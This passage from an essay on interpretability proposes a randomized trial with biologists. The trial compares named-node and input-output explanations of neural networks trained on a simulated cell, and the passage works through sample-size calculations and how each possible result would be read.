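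The other methods also found patterns that were easy to misread. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function wasn't directly related to it. When Jonas and Kording summarised the whole chip's activity as six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches were correct, but they didn't explain how the chip processes information.

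Engineers can explain how a computer chip works. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small memory stores) to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Engineers have a name for each module and know how its outputs depend on its inputs, so their understanding combines meaningful parts with an input-output explanation of each part. That is a good reason to test both kinds of explanation together as well as separately.

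Jonas and Kording themselves judged that the methods had fallen short. A stricter test would be to give the methods' results to people who don't know the chip and ask them to predict what it will do, or to repair a broken one.

Lindsay sees a problem with testing methods on systems that researchers already understand. Someone who knows the answer can read it into the results, and methods that look for simple mechanisms have an advantage on systems built by hand. She recommends using trained networks whose workings nobody knows yet. Researchers would analyse a network, form a hypothesis about how it works, and test that hypothesis with a new experiment on the same network. But this would again test understanding of a network. To test understanding of a phenomenon, researchers can use a known mechanism if they hide it from the participants and write the questions before seeing any explanations.

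### A proposal for the missing trial

The numbers in this proposed trial are illustrative. It would start with a simulated cell in which 60 genes feed eight processes, with some genes feeding more than one process. The cell's growth would depend on combinations of processes. The processes would have real biological names, and the genes would have only code numbers. In a few places the cell would work differently from the textbook, so that participants couldn't answer from memory.

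The designers would train a visible network and an ordinary one on the same simulated cells, and adjust them until they were equally accurate on new cells. They would also compare each named node with the process it stands for, which is easy in a simulation, and check whether blocking the node in the network has the same effect as blocking the process in the simulated cell. In the first version of the trial, only nodes that passed these checks would keep their names. Otherwise a poor result for named nodes could mean either that the names were wrong or that correct names don't help.

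The participants would be biologists. The designers would assign them at random to four groups:

- **Input-output explanations.** Members study attributions for the genes, also added up by process, and curves showing how growth depends on important genes. Half of them study the ordinary network and half the visible one, to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the network.
- **Named nodes.** Members study node importance scores, the nodes' values in sample cells, and a diagram of how the nodes combine.
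- **Shuffled names.** Members study the same material as the named-node group, but with the names swapped at random.
- **Both kinds.** Members study the material of the first two groups, all from the visible network.

Every participant would get the same list of genes in each process, because any biologist could look these genes up in a database. The node diagrams wouldn't show individual genes, so a node's name would be the only link between the node and its genes. If the diagrams did show genes, people in the shuffled-name group could use the list to work out the correct names.

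All groups would study for 40 minutes, because with unlimited time the group with both kinds of explanation might do better just by spending longer on the problem. The designers would then take the explanations away but let participants keep their notes, since some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned.

Each participant would answer 20 two-choice questions, ten about unseen cells and ten about interventions. The simulated cell, not the network, would determine the correct answers. Some questions would concern cells that both networks get wrong, so that people couldn't answer everything correctly by copying a network. Half of the interventions would change genes, and half would use a drug that acts on a process in a way that no genetic change can imitate. If all the interventions were of one type, the choice of questions could favour one kind of explanation.

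Participants would also complete two separately scored tasks. In the first, they would receive an explanation of a network trained on deliberately flawed data, in which one gene's recorded activity depends partly on growth, as if a laboratory had taken its samples too late. They would have to say which finding they distrust. In the second, they would choose the next experiment from five options. The designers would score each option by how differently two rival hypotheses explain its possible results.

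### How many scientists would it take?

Suppose that 75% of answers are correct with one kind of explanation and 60% with another. If each person answers only one question, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1875 + 0.24)}{0.0225} \approx 149.$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.75 and $p_2$ is 0.60. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Four groups of about 150 would require about 600 biologists, who would be hard to find.

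Asking each person more questions reduces this number, but 20 answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from 20 people. A good biologist tends to get many questions right, so her answers are correlated. If $m$ is the number of questions and $\rho$ the correlation between two answers by the same person, each group needs

$$n_m = n\,\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

people. The table uses 150 for $n$ and rounds up:

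| Questions per person | People per group if $\rho = 0.1$ | People per group if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | 42 | 66 |
| 20 | 22 | 51 |
| 40 | 19 | 48 |

Asking each person 20 questions instead of one greatly reduces the number of people needed, but going from 20 to 40 hardly reduces it further. However many questions each person answers, a group needs at least $150\rho$ people, which is 15 if $\rho$ is 0.1 and 45 if it is 0.3. A small pilot study could estimate $\rho$. Colin and colleagues had 30 people per group with 21 answers each, enough to detect this difference if $\rho$ were 0.1 but not if it were 0.3. Hase and Bansal had only about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, which helps explain their wide confidence intervals.

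These numbers assume a difference of 15 percentage points, which is plausible between a good explanation and none, since Grad-CAM's advantage with the huskies and wolves was even larger. Two good explanations may differ much less. Detecting a difference between 65% and 60% requires nearly 1,500 people per group with one question each, or more than 200 with 20 questions each and a $\rho$ of 0.1. The trial also has two main comparisons: named nodes against input-output explanations, and named nodes against nodes with shuffled names. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm equally between them would require groups about a fifth larger.

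Adding participants can't make up for having too few questions. If named nodes happen to help with two of the ten interventions, testing a thousand participants would measure this benefit precisely, but wouldn't show whether it extends to ten other interventions. Hase and Bansal accounted for this by resampling both people and questions when they calculated their confidence intervals. The proposed trial should do the same and use several simulated cells with different mechanisms.

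### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Named nodes beat both input-output explanations and shuffled names | Accurate names help people understand this kind of phenomenon |
| Named nodes and shuffled names do equally well, and both beat input-output explanations | Seeing how the parts combine helps, but the names don't |
| Input-output explanations beat named nodes | Hidden nodes are not worth the reader's time here, even with accurate names |
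| Both kinds together beat either kind alone | Each provides something that the other lacks |
| Both kinds together do worse than the better one alone | People can't make good use of so much material in 40 minutes |
| All groups do equally well | The explanations are equally useful or equally useless |

To interpret the last result, the designers would need a fifth group that sees only the network's predictions. As for the first result, people may do worse with shuffled names because wrong names mislead them, not because right names help. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, the group with uninformative maps did slightly worse than the group without explanations in two of the three tasks. A small extra group whose nodes have numbers instead of names could separate the two effects. The right names help if people do better with them than with numbers, and wrong names do harm if people given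 shuffled names do worse than the numbered group.

The results could also differ between tasks. Named nodes might help people predict a drug's effect on a process, while input-output explanations might work better for changes to single genes. A laboratory could then choose the explanation that suits its planned experiment. It would be more worrying if people shown named nodes predicted growth best but noticed the planted error least often. That would suggest that familiar names make people less critical, which is dangerous with real laboratory data, where nobody knows where the errors are.

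The designers could then repeat the trial with nodes that match the processes they are named after only as closely as nodes in published networks do. If accurately named nodes improved understanding but these typical ones didn't, laboratories would gain more from measuring the processes their nodes represent than from naming more nodes.
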